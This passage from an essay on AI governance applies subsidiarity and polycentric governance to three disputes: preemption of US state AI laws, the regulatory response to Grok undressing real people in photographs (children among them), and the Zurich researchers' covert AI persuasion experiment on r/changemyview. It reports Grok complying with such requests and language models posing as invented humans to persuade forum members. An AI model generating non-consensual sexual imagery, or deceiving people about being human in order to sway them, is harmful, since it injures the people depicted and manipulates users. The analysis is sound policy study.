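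The size of that spillover depends on the duty. An employer in Denver can assess the impact of its hiring software without affecting anyone in Texas, and a developer can often add a restriction that applies only to users in one place. But retraining a shared model can affect users everywhere. The White House's distinction between developing AI and using it partly matches this difference, but a developer that dislikes a rule has a reason to say it can't comply without retraining.

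Spillovers can also favor regulation. If one state lets a developer release a model that helps someone attack power grids, the damage may well occur in another state. Fiefia accepted this and would have the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. If the aim is to prevent such disasters, subsidiarity rules out relying only on the state where the developer works. It still allows states to regulate these risks too, since a second set of checks might catch something the federal one misses.

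#### Blocking a law without replacing it

If Congress had cancelled Colorado's original act and done nothing else, the gap would have been partial. A woman in Denver whom a company's software rejected for a job could still have sued under ordinary discrimination law. But the act would no longer have required anyone to check the software in advance, and she might never have learned that software played a part in the decision, which would have made it hard to sue.

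The bills in Congress include federal rules, but these don't always cover what states would lose. The June draft, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), would have required developers that had more than $500 million in annual revenue and built the most powerful models to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. Fines would have reached up to $1 million per violation per day. The plans would have covered severe risks, and the draft defined a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage.

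Racial bias in a hiring model is far below that threshold. The draft could therefore have stopped a state from regulating how developers train such a model, while providing no federal rule in its place. Texas, which prohibits companies from developing AI that encourages suicide, might have a similar problem under the White House framework. In AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), a law professor says that a federal law along those lines "could knock out parts of Texas's AI code". The FRONTIER Act would leave a smaller gap, because its restrictions on states more closely match what it regulates.

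In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it were more protective than the federal one. This resembles the pesticide case, in which the town of Hudson could add to federal and provincial rules. Floor preemption works well when everyone agrees on what counts as more protection. But a strict age check protects children while somewhat reducing everyone's privacy, and a court would have to decide which of these counts. The Colorado dispute raised the same problem, because the state saw its act as protection from discrimination and the Justice Department saw it as a cause of discrimination.

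Subsidiarity passes the decision test on one point. If both sides want someone to require tests for discrimination, it rules out cancelling the state's requirement without replacing it, because the federal government can't do a job better by declining to do it. But opponents of the tests don't share that aim. If they think the burdens of testing outweigh its benefits, they want no requirement at all. Once Congress proposes a serious rule of its own, subsidiarity creates a presumption in favor of the states, and the parties go back to arguing about how large the spillovers are and how much they matter.

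Under polycentric governance, both levels of government should be able to act, and courts should resolve conflicts. All of the bills are compatible with this, since each would leave the states some powers.

### Grok's sexualized images of real people

In late December 2025, xAI introduced picture editing for Grok on X, a social network with the same owner. Users asked Grok to undress real people in photographs, and it often complied, even when the photograph showed a child. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, repeats a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group estimated the number from a sample, so it is not a minimum, but even a small fraction of that many images would be a serious failure.

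The person in the photograph has the best claim to decide whether anyone may make such an image, but she may not learn of it until strangers have seen it. The company controls the model. Governments can ban the images or block the service. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has a role because X's European headquarters are in Dublin. American states can use their own consumer and criminal laws.

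| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom | Asked X how it was protecting British users |
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 9 January | The company | Limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporarily blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened an investigation into X |
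| 14 January | California | Opened an investigation into xAI |
| 14 January | The company | Announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothes |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act |
| February | Ireland | Opened a data protection inquiry into X |
| 7 May | European Union | Negotiators agreed to ban AI "nudification" tools |
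| 1 August | Minnesota | Its own ban on such tools took effect |
| 2 October | A federal appeals court | Temporarily blocked Minnesota's ban |
| 14 October | Ofcom | Reported that it had not yet decided whether X broke the law |
| 2 December | European Union | Its ban began to apply |

#### Did the overlap help?

X restricted Grok about three weeks after introducing the feature, before any of these regulators had finished an investigation. The overlap between their powers probably made this first remedy faster. Indonesia and Malaysia could block the service within days, while Ofcom and the Commission could threaten large fines but needed much longer to impose them. If X had faced only one of these bodies, it might have waited. The blocks, the inquiries and the public anger all came within about two weeks, so their order can't show which mattered most.

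The volunteer's dilemma wasn't much of a problem here, because each authority had its own reason to act. A minister who blocks an app that undresses children in photos gets credit at home, but gets none if only the neighbouring country blocks it.

The quick remedy was incomplete. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) mentions that Reuters found Grok still sexualizing people in photographs after users said those people had not consented. The slower investigations overlapped, since Ofcom, the Commission and the Irish regulator were all examining the same company over the same images. But they applied different laws, and a separate investigation can find things the others miss. Ofcom found that some accounts without age checks could still see pornography on X, and X changed its service.

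Ofcom still had no decision by mid-October, and the Commission had none by early December. Nothing on the public record shows that one was waiting for the other, and a single regulator might have been just as slow.

Having several authorities did not prevent gaps either. X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and in one it called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If she is right, the law already covered the risk and the failure was in applying it.

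In Britain, Ofcom said it could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app because of a gap in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots. The company nevertheless restricted the app after talking to Ofcom, first blocking images of real people in revealing clothes and later stopping people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image tool. Ofcom is monitoring these restrictions, but its power to enforce them is less clear than its power over X. Limits based on the user's location also do little to protect a woman in Britain if someone abroad uploads her photograph.

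#### What the principles recommend

Musk's early answer was that people who made illegal images with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded them. That leaves responsibility with the user, the lowest level. If everyone wants to prevent the images, subsidiarity doesn't allow punishing users to be the only safeguard. The user is causing the harm and the person in the photograph can't stop it, so someone with power over the tool has to act. xAI can hardly reject the aim, since it says it "strictly prohibits" users from making sexualized images of people without their consent.

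But subsidiarity doesn't choose between the company, Ofcom, the Commission and an American state, all of which wanted or claimed to want the images to stop. Polycentric governance gives all of them a role. It would reject any claim by X to be the sole judge of its own product, although no company could make that claim against a country's criminal law.

Companies could face civil penalties of up to $500,000 under Minnesota's ban on AI nudification (CBS News, *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*). xAI sued three days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricted far too much speech. A federal judge twice refused to suspend the ban (FOX 9, *Minnesota's AI nudification ban remains in effect after legal challenge from xAI*, 2026), but the appeals court then suspended it temporarily (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified'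 photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), the Justice Department supported xAI in this case too. In its March framework, the White House had said that states should keep general laws that protect children but should not penalize developers for what other people do with AI. Minnesota's ban protects children and penalizes developers, so both sides could cite the framework. xAI mainly argues that the ban violates freedom of speech, and neither subsidiarity nor polycentric governance determines how much free-speech protection image tools deserve.

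#### What the European ban added

The European Union's ban is part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. The main provision, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), forbids selling or using an AI system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts without that person's explicit consent. The ban also applies to systems that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

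This arrangement is close to the Catholic idea of subsidiarity, because the person in the picture decides and a much larger body helps her by enforcing her decision. It also makes the regulators' job easier in one respect. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission has to examine how a platform assessed and reduced its risks. Under the new ban, a tool can be illegal because it lacks adequate safeguards, even if no large platform spreads the images. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, up to 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

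Enforcement, which national authorities share with the AI Office, was only partly ready. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

On the first morning of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers, people in Germany and Italy could still open nine of the ten most visited nudification sites. For *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) and Benjamin Shultz tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photograph. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. This suggests that the sites mostly took the user's word about consent. The test doesn't prove that they broke the law, because the picture showed no real person,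 and one morning is too soon to judge the ban.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The new rule probably helps with the separate nudification sites, since they are not very large platforms that have to file risk reports. The Commission already had an investigation into X open and could have finished it without the ban.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview

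People on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with millions of members, post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used language models to write replies, which they posted from accounts that looked human. Some accounts claimed invented experiences, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used a second model to guess the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from that person's earlier posts.

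The forum's rules prohibited bots and undisclosed AI-written comments. The researchers later acknowledged breaking those rules. They argued that society needed to know how persuasive AI could be in a real setting, and that telling people in advance would have made the experiment unrealistic. They informed the volunteer moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the members on 26 April.

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones did. The researchers decided not to publish it after the protests, so it never went through peer review. They also couldn't be sure that everyone they persuaded was human.

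Several bodies had some authority over the experiment, but their powers were very different.

| Body | Could it forbid the experiment? | Could it punish anyone? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moderators | Yes, within the forum, but they couldn't recognize the comments | They could remove comments and ban accounts | Complained to the university and told the members |
| Reddit | Yes, across the whole site | It could close accounts and take legal action | Closed the accounts and announced formal legal demands |
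| The ethics committee | No, it could only advise | No | Advised the researchers in 2024 to follow the platform's rules |
| The university | Yes, as the researchers' employer | It could discipline them | Gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews |

Swiss law did not make up for the committee's weak position. It requires official ethics approval for research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body, but not for an experiment on persuasion in a forum.

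The researchers defended themselves partly by saying that the ethics committee had reviewed their project. The university replied that the committee's assessment was not binding and that the researchers were responsible for their actions. Accountability failed in that each party could shift responsibility to another, though someone did face a mild consequence in the form of the warning. The members the researchers had deceived received an explanation but had no vote in the university and no say in the punishment.

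Subsidiarity fairly clearly favours the forum here. The rule concerned how members talk to one another and stopped nobody from studying persuasion elsewhere, so any definition of subsidiarity that covers voluntary associations, as Cahill's does, would leave it to the forum. The researchers could reply that knowledge about AI persuasion benefits everyone and that no single forum can provide it. That might justify a higher authority in overriding the rule, but the researchers were not one. They had no responsibility for governing the forum, and Reddit, which did, had not approved the experiment. Subsidiarity therefore gave them no grounds to override the rule, even if one accepts their aim.

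The moderators also questioned whether the Zurich researchers had needed to break the rule. They pointed out that OpenAI had used posts from the forum to test how persuasive its models were, without sending replies to forum members. The researchers could answer that only a live discussion shows how people respond, so this part of the argument depends on how much the more realistic test added.

Applying subsidiarity made no practical difference, because the forum's rules and Reddit's user agreement already prohibited what the researchers did. It would have mattered more if Reddit had given them permission over the moderators' objections. Reddit's contract with its users and moderators gives the company greater authority on its own site, but subsidiarity would have required it to show why the forum shouldn't decide.

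The moderators had a clear rule for the whole four months but couldn't enforce it because they struggled to detect violations, while Reddit's systems caught many of the accounts. Since most definitions of subsidiarity protect a body's authority only if it can do the job, someone could argue that authority over AI comments should move up to Reddit. The Catholic version suggests a better arrangement, in which Reddit helps moderators detect the comments and each forum decides whether to allow them.

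Polycentric governance recommends several independent checks, and this experiment had them. They failed because the committee that knew about the plan couldn't stop it, and the moderators, who could have, didn't know about it. Another advisory committee would not have helped. A duty to ask the moderators before starting would have informed the people able to stop the experiment. The university promised afterwards to coordinate with online communities before such studies.

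### Comparing the disputes

In each dispute, subsidiarity ruled out an answer that someone had defended or might defend, as long as the parties shared an aim. Other factors determined the outcome.

| Dispute | Answer that subsidiarity excludes | Shared aim it needs | What has settled the matter so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Cancelling a state's protection and putting nothing in its place | Someone should require the protection | Colorado's replacement statute, and the absence of a federal one |
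| Grok's images | Leaving prevention to users | Nobody should appear undressed without consent | The company's technical restrictions, under threat from governments |
| r/changemyview | Letting outside researchers override the forum's rule by themselves | The forum should be able to govern its own discussions | Reddit's control over accounts, and the researchers' decision not to publish |

Each excluded answer would have left a job undone or let someone act without authority over the people affected. Subsidiarity ruled out much less when two bodies both had a real claim and were ready to act. It didn't settle whether Colorado or a Congress with a serious bill should decide, or whether Ofcom or the Commission should. Polycentric governance ruled out even less, because hardly anyone in these disputes claimed to be the only authority.

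Technical control worked fastest. X could change what Grok did in a day, and Reddit could close an account at once, while Ofcom and the Commission spent most of a year on investigations. The people with the most obvious stake, such as the woman in the photograph or the Reddit member persuaded by an account posing as a rape victim, could do little until somebody with control over the system took their side. Statutes mattered mostly because regulators might later use them, except in Colorado, where the legislature ended the dispute over its act by repealing it.

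Three cases chosen for their prominence can't show how often any of this happens. A school and a developer that quietly agree on a chatbot's settings leave no lawsuit or news report, so disputes that the principles helped to resolve early would be missing. All three cases involved American companies, and xAI was a party to two of them. A company less willing to fight regulators might have produced a different record.

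The cases are also easier than many disputes over AI norms. Few people openly defend undressing strangers in photographs or secretly experimenting on a forum's members, so those involved could share an aim in a way that the religious school and the ministry can't. Only the Colorado case involved a deep disagreement about what the AI system ought to do, and there the legislature changed the law before a court could rule. The investigations of X and the challenge to Minnesota's ban were still open in the autumn of 2026, and their results could change the assessment of whether the overlap did more good than harm.
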